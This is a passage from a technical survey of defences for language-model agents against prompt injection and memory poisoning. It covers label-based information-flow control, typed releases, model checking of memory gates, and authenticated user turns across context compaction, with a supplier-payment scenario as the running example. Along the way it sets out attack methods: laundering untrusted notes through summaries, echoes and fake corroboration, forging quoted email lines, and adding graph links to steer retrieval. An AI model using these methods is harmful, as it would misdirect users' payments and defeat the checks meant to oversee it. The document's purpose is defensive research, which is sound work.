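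μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every outcome q, with Σ ω(q) ≤ 1.

Suppose the agent, given one version of the page, pays the account on file 70% of the time, asks a person 20% of the time and otherwise never finishes. With the other version, the figures are 60% and 30%. Taking the larger figure for each outcome gives ω values of 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to 1, so the theorem allows this difference. If the second version gave 50% and 40%, the ω values would have to add up to at least 1.1, which is impossible for a program without endorsements if only the page differs. For programs that always finish, the two sets of probabilities must be identical. In general, the statistical distance between them is at most the average probability of not finishing, which is 10% here.

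The proof constructs ω by running a modified version of the program that skips any computation as soon as its label becomes untrusted and returns an empty value instead. This version is at least as likely as the original to reach each outcome the observer can see. It also gives the same probabilities for both pages, because it never uses the text in which they differ. The theorem assumes only that the model has some probability of giving each reply to a conversation, so it holds even if the model behaves badly. Someone still has to label the data sources correctly and put a check in every sensitive tool.

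Endorsement weakens the result in a controlled way. A second theorem rules out leaks of secrets caused by endorsing data, whatever untrusted inputs an attacker chooses, but it doesn't protect a payment that relies on the endorsed data. Garby and colleagues' test agent, Randori, may write endorsements into its program before it reads untrusted data. Both successful attacks on it involved the same request to pay a bill as described in a file, which the attacker had replaced. Without endorsements the attack fails, but so does the user's task. Removing endorsements lowered the number of completed runs from 36 to 30 of 48 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5.

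Retries were harder to allow in Randori than in CaMeL, because an error message can depend on untrusted data and would then taint the next attempt. Randori therefore retries its program on an artificial copy of the bank, whose responses are trusted, and runs it on the real data only once it works.

Garby and colleagues object that FIDES ignores flows through control, such as the visit to the lender's website, and that these flows matter most in agents because a model's reply can be both data and code. They add that when FIDES lets a short answer through, an auditor can't tell an intended exception from a leak, whereas an endorsement in LLMbda is a visible line of code. The objection is strong for secrets. It is weaker for payments, unless the policy accepts short untrusted answers. FIDES raises the session's label whenever the planner reads untrusted text, and the payment rule checks that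 label.

### Programs that must pass a type checker

In LLMbda, the interpreter checks labels while the program runs. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) adds a check before the program starts. Its system, ELBA, requires the model to answer with a Haskell program of a given type and runs the program only if it passes the type checker. If it fails, the model gets the error message and tries again.

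They demonstrate this with an agent that compiles bibliographies from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. The function that writes to the bibliography file accepts only values of type `Trusted Bib`, and only the function that fetches a record from DBLP can create one. The type Item(o, a) uses hidden constructors in the same way. Another type lists the effects the program may have, so a program that calls Haskell's general file-writing function fails the check. In 100 test tasks, an ordinary agent with web search got the authors, year or identifier wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations, while the typed agent made no such errors in 925 citations.

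A program can also call the model again, for example to decide what to do about a search result. Haskell infers the required type from where the call occurs, so the new program the model writes must be at least as restricted as the one that requested it.

Zhou and colleagues prove that any property a language's type system guarantees for all well-typed programs also holds when those programs call a model in this way. They replace each call with an ordinary function that requests code from the model, type-checks it, and runs it if it passes. The result is a program in the original language, so the existing guarantee applies to it. The proof limits how deeply calls can be nested and treats the model as a fixed function from prompts to programs.

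The theorem extends existing guarantees to agents, so an agent's guarantees depend on what the types and libraries already ensure. For integrity labels, ELBA uses LIO, the Haskell library that compares labels at run time. The type checker ensures that generated code can act only through LIO, but LIO can still stop a program that has passed the type check. ELBA uses LIO's sealed values instead of a quarantined model. A sub-agent can read a web page in a separate computation, use any tools that its lowered label permits, and return a sealed answer.

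Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. With no attacker, the systems completed this many:

| Model | ELBA, checks on | CaMeL, checks on | ELBA, checks off | CaMeL, checks off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 10 | 5 | 18 | 15 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 | 6 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10 | 5 | 16 | 17 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 | 4 | 14 | 13 |

ELBA completes more tasks than CaMeL when both enforce their policies, probably because its agents can read some data before deciding on the next step. It also takes about three times as long. Each figure comes from a single run of 21 tasks, so small differences mean little, but ELBA still completed more tasks than CaMeL with enforcement on in the larger set of runs under attack. Enforcement still reduces the number of tasks ELBA completes by close to half.

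Every model resisted all the standard attacks in both systems, even with the checks off, so those attacks did not test the labels. Zhou and colleagues point out that stronger attacks exist, and that OpenAI's automated attack system GPT-Red consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences. They therefore simulated the worst case. Whenever a sub-agent received text containing an attack, they deleted its real task and left only that text, so that the sub-agent would follow the attacker's instructions.

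Between 114 and 310 of 735 attacks succeeded with the checks off, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them on. The benchmark did score 29 harmless page visits as successes, but Zhou and colleagues reviewed and discounted them. The share of user tasks completed fell from 67–76% to 40–48% with the checks on. The drop in successful attacks is much better evidence for enforced labels than the ordinary benchmark scores are, because it doesn't depend on the model noticing the attack.

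### Smaller joins

All these systems avoid the join by keeping untrusted text away from the model that acts. Another approach leaves the text in the window and tries to find which parts affected the response. Shoaib Ahmed Siddiqui and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2024. According to Costa and colleagues' summary, the system looks for a subset of the messages in the window that gives a similar response, regenerates the response from that subset alone, and labels it with the join of the subset's labels.

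Generating the response again is important because it removes the discarded page from the input. But the system chose the subset based on the full window, so the page may have influenced which trusted messages remained. If two trusted notes give different accounts for the same supplier, a stranger's page could determine which note the system keeps. Unless something rules out this implicit flow, the smaller label doesn't imply noninterference.

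RTBAS, which Peter Yong Zhong and colleagues presented in 2025, decides which labels to pass on by estimating influence from the model's attention values or a second model's judgement. A planted sentence with a low score can still change the output, and the influence weights in Ouyang and Hou's MemLineage have the same weakness. Such estimates may be useful for deciding which notes a person should review first. But if a system uses one to remove an untrusted label, the proofs that rely on the join no longer apply.

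Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, makes the unit smaller instead and asks what may determine each field of a tool call. The system, CXI, divides text into trusted state and writable context, meaning anything an attacker could have written or influenced. Writable context W may determine a protected field X only through a typed release D, a value that trusted code has checked and approved for that one field:

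W ↛ X unless W → D → X

Suppose a coding agent reads an error log that names a faulty file. Trusted code can check that the path is valid in the project and release it for the `file_path` field only. The log's contents therefore can't determine which tool is used or set the field that records a person's approval, even if they include the word "approved". The agent may quote the log in a comment, but the quotation counts as writable context again if another agent later reads it. Notes in memory also still count as influenced by their sources, and a read from memory without a label fails.

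A similar rule covers whether the call is made at all, so the log can't trigger a second attempt or an extra payment. For content that has effects of its own, such as a code patch or a database command, trusted code must approve the exact change. The gate ties all these approvals to one description of the action, and any later alteration invalidates them.

A model still has to generate some of the protected fields. With open-weight models, CXI's strictest method builds a separate prompt for each field, containing only trusted state and values released for that field. The model starts each prompt without any stored computation from earlier ones. Ordinary code then assembles the fields into a tool call. The join for each field is small because its prompt contains little, so this method doesn't need to estimate influence.

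CXI also has weaker variants. One prevents the model from attending to the original untrusted text while it generates a protected field, but that text may already have influenced earlier output that the model can still read. With commercial models accessed through an API, CXI can only record what each prompt contained.

Santos-Grueiro claims a guarantee for the gate but explicitly does not claim noninterference for the model. The guarantee assumes that every action passes through the gate, that the policy classifies each field correctly, and that the record of influences is complete. In 400 test episodes with coding agents, no unauthorised action got through, and the agents completed 231 tasks safely. Of the other 169 episodes, 73 ended with output that the software couldn't parse, 61 ended without approval for the proposed change, and 35 ended with an approved change that didn't solve the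 task.

A typed release can still give an outsider a choice among valid values. The log's author may direct the agent to the wrong file in the right project. For the purchasing agent, a release that accepts any account on the approved list would let whoever wrote a web page choose which approved account gets the money.

### Warnings and checks

A simpler option is to write the label into the prompt and ask the model to take it into account, as in Shub Argha's tests. This doesn't block legitimate tasks, but contamination still occurred in a third of Argha's cases, and an attacker who can try many wordings will look for those cases.

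FIDES directly compares keeping labels with enforcing them. In the runs without enforcement, the system kept labels and hid untrusted values, but the planner could still open those values and carry on, and 21 attacks succeeded. No attack succeeded once the gate checked the labels. In the worst-case test of ELBA, a warning would have been unlikely to help, because the sub-agents' only instructions were the attacker's.

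The published evidence for FIDES, CaMeL, LLMbda, ELBA and CXI comes from benchmarks and constructed tests, not from use in products. The product controls that Zhou and colleagues describe are coarser. Claude Code combines an operating-system sandbox with rules that match the text of shell commands. Zhou and colleagues cite a March 2026 user report that a fault let forbidden commands through if they came second in a chain. Google's Chrome browser limits which websites an agent may read or change. Such controls can stop an agent from opening a file or a site, but they do not label what the agent has already read and saved in a note.

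## Model checking the path from stored note to action

A model checker can try every order in which an agent might store, rewrite, retrieve and act on the March note, but only in a formal model with a finite number of states, and nobody can list the states of a language model.

### Agents as finite-state models

The usual solution is to model only the program around the language model. The formal model records which notes are in the store, what labels they have, and whether the agent is waiting for a person. Wherever the real program would call the language model, the formal model permits every output the program could act on, and the checker follows each one. If the search finds no violation, the property holds in the formal model whatever the language model does, even if an attacker controls it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies on specifying,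 checking and enforcing rules for agents. It describes one such design, which treats the language model as a non-deterministic oracle (a component that may return any answer) inside a finite-state machine.

A note's text can have infinitely many values, so the formal model keeps only a few features of the note, such as its origin and whether it names an account. The checker can't find a violation that depends on a feature the modeler left out.

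*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) automates this modelling for agents whose developers lay out the steps as a graph. Each node is a language model call, a tool, a branching point or a human review, and each edge is a permitted next step. The paper's tool, AgentProof, extracts the graph from programs written in four common frameworks. It turns each rule into a small automaton that reads the steps one at a time and enters a failure state when a step breaks the rule. It then searches every pair of graph node and automaton state that a run could reach. If a pair includes a failure state, the path to that pair is a counterexample. The number of pairs is at most the number of nodes times the number of automaton states, and the largest search in the tests covered 24 pairs.

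AgentProof can check whether every path to the purchasing agent's payment tool goes through a person. It removes the human review nodes from the workflow graph and tests whether the payment node is still reachable. Xavier and colleagues tried AgentProof on 18 workflows they wrote themselves. Ten had no human review, and five had structural faults, such as a branch that leads nowhere. The set was designed to include faults, so these counts don't estimate how common such problems are in real products. In one workflow, the graph search found a missing review step that ten random runs had not exposed.

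AgentProof assumes that every branch can be taken, so it may report violations that could never happen. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. In one framework, LangGraph, it recognises a review step by the word "human" in the step's name, so a step called `humanize_text` would presumably count as a review.

The rules can also be wrong. One example policy, "Deploy approval", is `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`. In AgentProof's notation, this means an approval must follow each deployment, so a workflow that deploys first and gets approval afterwards would pass. Having a language model write the rules may not help. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. The syntax was valid in 96.1% of cases, but the meaning was right in only 24.8%.

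The main limitation for stored notes is that the graph describes steps, not data. It can show that a payment follows a memory search, but not that the account number came from a web page. An agent that runs in an open loop also has very little graph to check, because any tool may follow each model call. According to Dantas and colleagues, most deployed agents choose their steps as they go, and the systems verified so far handle only 5 to 30 actions. The memory and the gate are better candidates for model checking because their rules stay the same however long the task is.

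### TMA-NM's rules for a stored item

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep state between sessions, names five properties these agents should preserve. The two that matter most for the March note are that its authority should not grow and its provenance should not be lost. An agent that forgets everything between sessions satisfies both trivially. TMA-NM, a memory design Louck published in June 2026, aims to preserve both and has a formal model in TLA+, a language for describing systems as states and steps.

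Each stored item has a text, an origin, a scope, a time of writing and an action class. The monitor sets the origin when the item is written, based on the channel it came through, and the origin determines the action class:

| Origin | Action class |
|---|---|
| Untrusted external | None |
| Agent | Inform |
| Trusted tool or user | Act |

An item derived from untrusted content is also untrusted, whoever writes it. The monitor can't inspect the internals of most tools, so it gives a tool's output the lowest trust level of any argument or retrieved note used in the call. Even if all these inputs are trusted, the output counts as trusted only if the tool is on an approved list.

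An untrusted value can still cause a consequential action if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user authorises that particular action. The authorisation is a single-use token that specifies the tool, the value and the amount. If someone swaps the account number after the user authorises the payment, the token no longer matches and the gate blocks the payment.

The gate applies this rule:

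```
v := the security-relevant value, e.g. the payee's account
U := the retrieved untrusted items that favour v
C := the independent trusted sources that confirm v

if U is empty                          → allow
if C has at least two members          → mark the items in U as elevated; allow
if the user has authorised this action → use up the authorisation; allow
otherwise                              → deny
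```

In the supplier case, the web page enters as untrusted external content. The agent's note about it would normally have the class *inform*, but it inherits the page's label and gets *none*. In April, the agent retrieves the note and proposes a payment to account 4471. The note favours that number, so U is not empty and the result depends on who else confirms it:

| Trusted sources that confirm 4471 | Result |
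|---|---|
| None | The user must authorise the payment |
| The company's supplier register | The user must authorise the payment |
| The register and the bank's confirmation service | The payment goes through |

In the second row, the rule as written becomes stricter, oddly, because a web page repeats a number the company already has on file. Without the March note, U would be empty and the agent could pay account 4471 based on the register alone. The provenance polynomials of Green and colleagues handle this case better, because they show that the register still supports the number after the page is removed.

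The rule also elevates whole items. Suppose the note contains both the account number and an email address for sending payment records. Once two sources have confirmed the account number, the address would apparently become trusted too, although nobody confirmed it.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, avoid this problem by giving each claim in a note its own authority. They studied the same failure and published their defence, PPMF, a month after Louck. For a claim q in a memory m, their rule is

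auth(q, m) ≤ the lowest authority among the sources that support q.

Only a recorded confirmation for the same user, target, type of action and scope can raise this limit. Purchases require more authority than outside registers can provide, so two matching registers would not be enough to authorize paying a supplier.

Xu and colleagues also measured how often summaries lose the source of their content. In cases derived from AgentDojo, 95.8% to 100% of the summaries presented outside text as something like the user's own history or an established procedure, even where few attacks succeeded. In their synthetic cases, notes written by Qwen2.5-14B led to the attacker's action 93.3% of the time without a defence and never with PPMF. The result depends on correct labels from the platform, as Louck's does. Xu and colleagues give a proof sketch for their rule but no machine-checked model.

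### Laundering as a change of state

In Louck's formal model, the attacker can launder an item through three kinds of transition:

- **Summarising** makes the content look harmless and removes the edge that links it to the web page.
- **Trusted-tool echo** has a trusted tool repeat the attacker's text, so that the edge leads to the tool.
- **Manufactured corroboration** adds more untrusted items that assert the same value.

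Louck uses these transitions to define malleability. Let D(x) be the label that a defence gives to item x, with the labels ordered untrusted ⊏ agent ⊏ trusted. (Higher means more trusted here, the reverse of the order used earlier for T and U.) The defence is malleable if, for some item x and some sequence τ of laundering steps,

D(τ(x)) ⊐ D(x).

A content filter is malleable if it rejects the web page's original wording but accepts the agent's summary. TMA-NM's label is not malleable in the model, because no laundering step can write to the origin field.

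The model makes this easier than it is in practice. Its PARAPHRASE transition edits the content and edge of an existing item and leaves its origin unchanged. A real agent reads the page and writes a separate note, which reaches the store through the agent's own channel. The monitor can give that note the page's label only if it has some record that the note was derived from the page. If that record is missing and the monitor labels the note "agent", U is empty and the gate allows the payment. If the monitor instead labels everything the agent writes after reading the page as untrusted, the result is label creep.

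The model checker can't find either problem, because paraphrasing always preserves the origin in the formal model. Louck acknowledges part of the difficulty, noting that a language model can piece together a value from several untrusted fragments in its context window without the monitor detecting the connection. Louck leaves tracking at that level of detail to future work.

### Three theorems about a small model

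Louck checks a property, here called Sec, which requires that no item of untrusted origin authorises a consequential action unless at least k independent trusted sources have elevated the item or the user has freshly authorised the action. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and k = 2. One setting selects the gate's rule. TLC, the model checker for TLA+, then explores every reachable state.

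| Theorem | Claim | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Any gate that relies on content, or on an edge derivable from content, is malleable and violates Sec | Violation: write untrusted item, paraphrase, act |
| T2 | Recording the origin at the time of writing is necessary | Violation when this is switched off |
| T3 | Origin labels with elevation are sufficient | No violation in 3,270 reachable states |

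T1 is a claim about "any gate", but a violation that TLC finds with one gate rule refutes only that rule. T1 therefore needs a further argument. As worded, it also needs the same exception as Sharma's theorem about content filters, because a gate that refuses everything never violates Sec.

With that exception, the claim about content needs no model checker, since an untrusted item with the same text as an accepted one gets the same decision. For gates that rely on derivation edges, the answer depends on whether the attacker can alter the edge. The coarse setting of MemLineage, from Ouyang and Hou, links a new note to everything the agent had just retrieved, regardless of the note's wording, so T1 does not cover this setting.

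T2 shows that this design fails without one of its parts, but another design might not need that part. For example, a gate that requires the user to authorise every payment satisfies Sec without recording any origins, although few people would want to use it. Louck does limit the claim to necessity "within the model".

T3 is close to true by definition. The only transition that performs a consequential action is ACT, and Louck describes its condition as "exactly the Security predicate for the new actor", so an action that violates Sec can't happen in the model. The search also confirms that no later transition makes an earlier action violate Sec, for example by overwriting an item that has already caused a payment. This would be valuable in a large design, but here a careful reader could check the few transitions by hand.

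Sec is also weaker than noninterference. If two trusted sources confirm both of a supplier's accounts, Sec still holds when a web page determines which one the agent pays, as in the earlier two-account program. Louck presents TMA-NM as an instance of nonmalleable information flow, but that condition requires comparing four runs, while Sec concerns only one.

To go beyond three slots, Louck uses an inductive invariant, a condition that is true at the start and remains true after every step:

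IndInv = TypeOK ∧ (acted ⇔ actedBy ∈ Slots) ∧ (acted ⇒ mem[actedBy].origin ≠ empty) ∧ Sec

TypeOK requires every field to have a permitted value. The next two conditions require any recorded action to belong to a slot in use. TLC started from every state that satisfies IndInv, including states the system could never reach, and confirmed that a single step always preserves IndInv. For a model of fixed size, this covers runs of any length.

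For larger models, Louck argues by hand. WRITE fills only empty slots, PARAPHRASE changes nothing the gate reads, ELEVATE requires two trusted sources, and ACT checks Sec itself. None of this depends on the number of slots or sessions. The argument is convincing because the transitions are simple, but Louck acknowledges that no proof assistant has checked it. *Memoir* (Douceur, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) gives a TLA+ safety proof for a Microsoft Research system, with 74 named theorems and 5,816 steps, each verified by software.

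Louck also tested the real monitor's code exhaustively on small sets of inputs, covering 120 configurations for the action rule and 64 combinations of confirming sources. These tests check the code against the design, which a proof about the TLA+ model alone would not do.

### The benchmark and its baselines

Louck's benchmark covers 12 fields, such as payroll and healthcare, and five types of tool, including payments and sending data. Eight models from six companies took part, among them GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The main comparison gave these percentages:

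| Defence | Direct attacks that succeed | Laundering attacks that succeed | Corroborated legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 |
| Content score | 0 | 68 | 100 |
| Lineage (derivation edges) | 0 | 47 | 100 |
| Capabilities and information flow | 84 | 68 | 100 |
| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 | 100 |

TMA-NM stopped all 192 attacks through each laundering channel, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 2.0% for the attack success rate per channel. In a larger study with differently worded attacks, it stopped all 4,032 (0 to 0.1%). Without a defence, 31.2% of those attacks succeeded (29.8 to 32.7%).

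These intervals describe chance variation in the language models' behaviour. They don't cover the risk of a wrong label, because the main benchmark gives every item its correct origin. The gate then applies a fixed rule to that origin, so a successful attack would have meant a bug in the code. Louck emphasises that each defence fails on exactly the channels the theorems predict, but fixed rules would produce that pattern anyway.

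The comparison with other defences is weaker still, because Louck built every baseline as a short rule representing a class of defence, instead of testing the actual rival systems.

The capability baseline, which represents systems like CaMeL and FIDES, assumes that stored memory is clean. Retrieved notes therefore have no untrusted label, and the baseline's results match those for no defence in every column. Louck calls this the baseline's best case, but the assumption removes the information that such a defence needs. With a store that kept its labels, FIDES would still treat the March note as untrusted in April. The 68% figure shows what happens when an agent discards its labels between sessions, and is little evidence about information-flow control with a labelled memory.

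The lineage baseline treats an item as trusted if it finds no strong edge to an untrusted source. Louck also tried the opposite default on three models. The success rate of attacks through summaries fell from 78% to zero, but trusted-tool echo still worked 74% of the time, and the rule blocked every legitimate action whose provenance was unclear. Echo works because the baseline accepts the edge from the trusted tool without checking the tool's inputs. A lineage system that recorded those inputs as parents could block it too. Louck replies that tying such a system to origins would make it an instance of TMA-NM, but by that definition no lineage system can match TMA-NM.

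The lineage rule also differs between studies. It stopped every direct attack in the main comparison, but in the larger study it let malicious notes cause actions if they were correctly attributed, and 24.4% of the most blatant attacks succeeded.

When origin labels were removed from TMA-NM, attacks succeeded as often as they did with no defense. Without elevation, attacks still failed, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77% because the gate blocked legitimate outside information that trusted sources had confirmed. The benchmark supplies those sources, and Louck did not measure how often a real company would have two of them for a routine decision.

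The test with Mem0 is more informative about real use because Mem0 rewrites what it stores. The monitor kept the origins in a separate record that Mem0 couldn't change. Across six models, attacks succeeded in 50.0% of 96 runs without the defence (interval 40.2 to 59.8%) and in none of 96 with it (0 to 3.8%). The agent carried out 95 of 96 legitimate actions in each condition. This suggests that developers can add origin labels to existing memory software without rebuilding it, although the test used only two attack scenarios and two legitimate ones.

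Louck also recreated four published attacks, including the email attack of Das and colleagues. The email attack succeeded 78% of the time without a defence, 44% when a language model judged the content, and never with TMA-NM. All these results come from one author. Promptfoo's *Long-Term Memory Authority Laundering*, a catalogue entry on the paper, confirms that the code and data exist but reports no independent reproduction.

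### Corroboration when sources are compromised

The two-source rule fails if an attacker controls both sources. Louck counts two sources as independent only if they have separate cryptographic identities, belong to separate administrative domains and don't rely on the same upstream data. In a test with three models, Louck made compromised sources confirm the attacker's value and compared a monitor that counts every source with one that counts each domain once. The last two columns give the attack success rate:

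| Compromised sources | Confirmations required | Every source counts | Each domain counts once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Two, independent | 2 | 67% | 67% |
| Two, same domain | 2 | 67% | 0% |
| Two, independent | 3 | 0% | 0% |

The third row supports counting domains, provided the monitor has an accurate record of which sources share a domain. If the supplier register and the bank's confirmation service took their data from the same directory, and nobody had recorded this, one false entry in the directory would produce two confirmations.

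Raising k protects better against compromised sources but sends more legitimate actions to the user for approval. Louck recommends two confirmations for routine, reversible actions, at least three for large payments and other actions that are hard to undo, and a fresh authorisation from the user for the most sensitive ones. Few small companies have three independent sources to confirm a supplier's bank account, so for a large invoice the agent would usually have to ask a person.

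## Failures at the boundaries the proofs assume

Louck's monitor labels text by the authenticated channel it came through, so its guarantees depend on each channel carrying only one author's words. But much of what a company's agent reads has several authors.

### One channel, several authors

Suppose an employee forwards an email thread to the purchasing agent and types "please pay this" at the top. The thread quotes an invoice from the supplier, then a reply that gives a new account number. The mail server can verify that the message came from the employee's account, but not who wrote each quoted line. If the monitor labels the whole message {user}, the new account number can go straight into a payment. If it labels the whole message as outside text, the employee's own request loses its authority.

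Finer labels need separate evidence for each part:

| Part of the message | Evidence of who wrote it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Please pay this" | The employee typed it while logged in | {user} |
| Quoted invoice | It matches an earlier message from the supplier in the company's archive | {supplier} |
| Quoted reply with the new account | No earlier message matches it | {unknown} |

The monitor has to find where each quotation starts and ends, and mail programs mark quotations in different ways. A stranger can also write a line that looks like the end of a quotation, so that the words after it seem to be the employee's. A safer design gives the employee one field for the instruction and another for the forwarded thread.

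Shared documents are harder to label, even if the software records who typed each character. Suppose the finance department writes "Do not pay account 4471" and an outside contractor deletes the first two words. Finance typed every remaining character, but the contractor reversed the meaning. The label therefore has to cover everyone who edited the sentence, including those who only deleted text, and it grows with each new editor.

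Systems also differ in how they treat pasted text. Jiang and colleagues' PerMIT treats it as untrusted. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence against compaction attacks that treats it as the user's own. Software can detect a paste, but it can't detect when someone copies an account number from a web page by hand.

Some agent software makes it harder to tell the user's instructions from those in outside data, a problem that *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls "attribution confusion". By default, the open-source framework smolagents passes tool output to the model in the user's role. Fei and colleagues combined smolagents with Progent, a defence that reads the user's latest message and writes a policy listing the permitted tools and arguments. The policy included the attacker's account in all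 16 banking tests, and the agent completed the attacker's action in 11 of them.

### When a long session becomes a summary

When a session nears the limit of the context window, many agent programs have a model summarise the earlier turns, then continue from the summary. Developers call this compaction. The summary mixes the user's requests with text from web pages and emails. In all 1,108 automatic compactions that Fei and colleagues recorded in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the summary became the latest user message, which is where Progent looks for the user's request.

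Progent normally writes one policy per session, and a later summary can't change it. But in tests with two requests per session, agents completed the second task in only 7 of 60 sessions with a fixed policy, compared with 41 of 60 when Progent wrote a new policy for each request. Fei and colleagues used per-request policies, so their results apply to a modified Progent.

They also prove a limit on any system that judges text without evidence of who wrote it. Let t be everything the system reads, including one record with an account number. Let P_L be the probability distribution of t when a legitimate source wrote that record, and P_A the distribution when an attacker did. If the system permits a payment to the account with probability p_L in the first case and p_A in the second, then

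p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of texts. The system's chance of permitting the payment depends only on t and lies between 0 and 1, so its averages under the two distributions can't differ by more than TV. A system that permits the payment exactly when t is more likely under P_L reaches this limit.

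If the distance between genuine and forged notices is 0.1, a system that accepts 95% of genuine notices must accept at least 85% of forged ones. If the attacker copies the genuine format perfectly, the system must accept 95% of forged notices. Evidence of authorship can lower these minimum rates, but a better summary or a cleverer judge can't.

The measurements fit the theorem. An injected instruction rarely resembles anything in a genuine notice, and two recent OpenAI models flagged it in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account or address. They mostly did not flag an account number that appeared as plain data. In another test, the user gave the landlord's account and asked what a notice said. The notice listed a different account. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies based on the summary allowed a payment to the notice's account in 290 of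 320 cases (91%), and in 59% of cases when a stronger model wrote the policies. Policies based on the user's own words never allowed it.

Removing account numbers from summaries is only a partial remedy. If the summary omits a number, a policy can contain it only through a correct guess, which has probability at most ℓ²2⁻ʰ, where ℓ is the policy's length in characters and h measures how unpredictable the number is, in bits. For a 1,000-character policy and a random ten-digit number, this bound is one in 10,000. None of the 918 policies written from summaries without the attacker's identifier contained it. But a policy can also allow payments to any payee, and 78 of 410 banking policies written from such summaries would have allowed the attacker's transfer.

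Fei and colleagues' proposed gate gives the policy writer only the user's own turns (and output from tools the operator trusts), while the agent still reads the summary. It works in three steps:

1. When a user's turn arrives, ordinary code attaches a keyed tag covering the text, its origin, the session and a counter.
2. At compaction, trusted code copies the tagged turns word for word and signs the complete ordered list.
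3. Before Progent writes a policy, the gate checks every tag, the order and the number of turns. If any check fails, the policy permits nothing.

The signature on the list stops an attacker from replaying or reordering old turns, and the count stops them from hiding a later cancellation. Fei and colleagues prove that the policy writer receives exactly the user's turns or nothing, assuming that the keys stay secret and that no trusted channel carries the attacker's text. An email thread labelled {user} would violate the second assumption.

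The checks take 0.25 to 0.40 milliseconds per request. The effect on the agent's work was harder to isolate in 40 test sessions under attack:

| Policy based on | What the agent reads | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| Latest user message | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 18 |
| Gate | Summary as a user message | 0 | 13 |
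| Gate | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
| Gate | User's turns only | 1 | 26 |
| User's request, no compaction | Full transcript | 2 | 27 |

Most of the lost tasks seem to come from working with a summary, because the agent completed 26 tasks through the gate when it read the user's turns instead. In these sessions, just moving the summary out of the user's role worked about as well as the gate. The gate did better in the rent test, where policies based only on the latest message left the payee unrestricted every time.

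The gate would help little in the supplier case. In April, the user asks the agent to pay an invoice but doesn't give an account number, so the request doesn't show which account is right, and the decision still depends on the March note's label.

OpenAI has made a simpler change to Guardian, the component of Codex that reviews risky actions. Since 15 October 2026, Guardian has attributed compaction summaries to the assistant instead of the user. Fei and colleagues' own version of this rule gave the same protection as their gate within a single process. It failed when records passed through a file that the agent could edit, because an attacker could replay old user messages from that file.

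### Retrieval that steers without adding text

An attacker can also influence an agent by changing which genuine notes it retrieves. *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team, studies memory systems that link notes through a graph of people, places and things. One of them, HippoRAG2, ranks notes with Personalized PageRank, in which a random walk starts from the entities in the question, follows links and regularly jumps back to its starting points. The agent receives the notes that the walk visits most often.

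Suppose the company's store holds two genuine invoices from a supplier, an old one with a closed account and a recent one with the current account. An attacker controls another agent that shares the store and uses it to add links from the supplier's name to the old invoice. The old invoice rises in the ranking and pushes the recent one out of the results, so the company's agent uses the closed account for the payment, even though every note it reads has a correct, trusted label. The earlier example `accounts[i]` has the same flaw, because `i` comes from a web page and selects the account.

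Fei and colleagues compare two tests. A provenance check raises an alarm if any note behind the answer is untrusted. A selection-integrity check removes the untrusted links, repeats the search and raises an alarm if the answer changes. By definition, only the second raises an alarm when every note is trusted but the untrusted links changed the answer. From this, they argue that no defence can close the gap if it only filters or reorders notes after retrieval, and that it has to examine the links before or during the search.

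The paper acknowledges that the theorem behind this claim follows almost directly from the definitions. The theorem also doesn't rule out information-flow control in general. Denning's rules would count the links as an input to the search and label every result with everyone who wrote a link. This is sound, but in a shared store it leads directly to label creep.

Their criterion for which systems are exposed is more useful. A search is vulnerable if added links can raise a note's score enough to cross the gap between the last note selected and the note the attacker wants in. In a revised version of the paper, the operator can calculate this in advance for PageRank. If the attacker adds a link of weight W from each starting entity s to the target note, the target gains approximately

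(1 − α) Σ π(s) · W / (W + str(s)),

where α is the chance of jumping back, π(s) is the share of time the walk spends at s, and str(s) is the total weight of the links already there. In one of their examples, α is 0.5 and W is 1. Four starting entities have π = 0.001 and str = 3, and a fifth has π = 0.012 and str = 20. The gain is 0.5 × (4 × 0.001/4 + 0.012/21), or about 0.00079. The gap was 0.00076, so the formula predicts that the target gets in, and it did, in fifth place. Across the tests with links to a chosen note, the search results changed every time the gain was at least as large as the gap.

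Changed results don't always harm the user, and the correct note stayed first in this example. In a separate test on questions the model had answered correctly, only 8.1% of the cases above the threshold ended in a harmful answer. In another test, an agent made transfers in a simulated ledger, and the added links misdirected 22 of the 499 transfers that would otherwise have been correct (the paper's first version gave 28). A provenance check on the retrieved notes allowed all 22.

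Five of the ten search methods that Fei and colleagues examined were vulnerable to attack. One method in the memory system Graphiti ranks notes by how often people have mentioned a fact. Repeating a user's own facts back to the system was enough to push the correct fact out of the results on 83% of the questions where the attack was feasible, and 70% of the previously correct answers became wrong.

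Fei and colleagues propose a defence for shared stores, the own-records rule, which counts another writer's link only if it touches one of that writer's own notes. An attacker can then steer the walk only through notes that carry the attacker's identity. In a test with two writers, the rule did not measurably reduce retrieval quality, whereas ignoring everything the other party wrote reduced it by 17.9 percentage points. They also prove that no more permissive filter of this kind keeps selection integrity for PageRank. An attacker can still attach many notes to a topic to crowd out others, which in the test memory could displace the correct note for up to 9.7% of questions.

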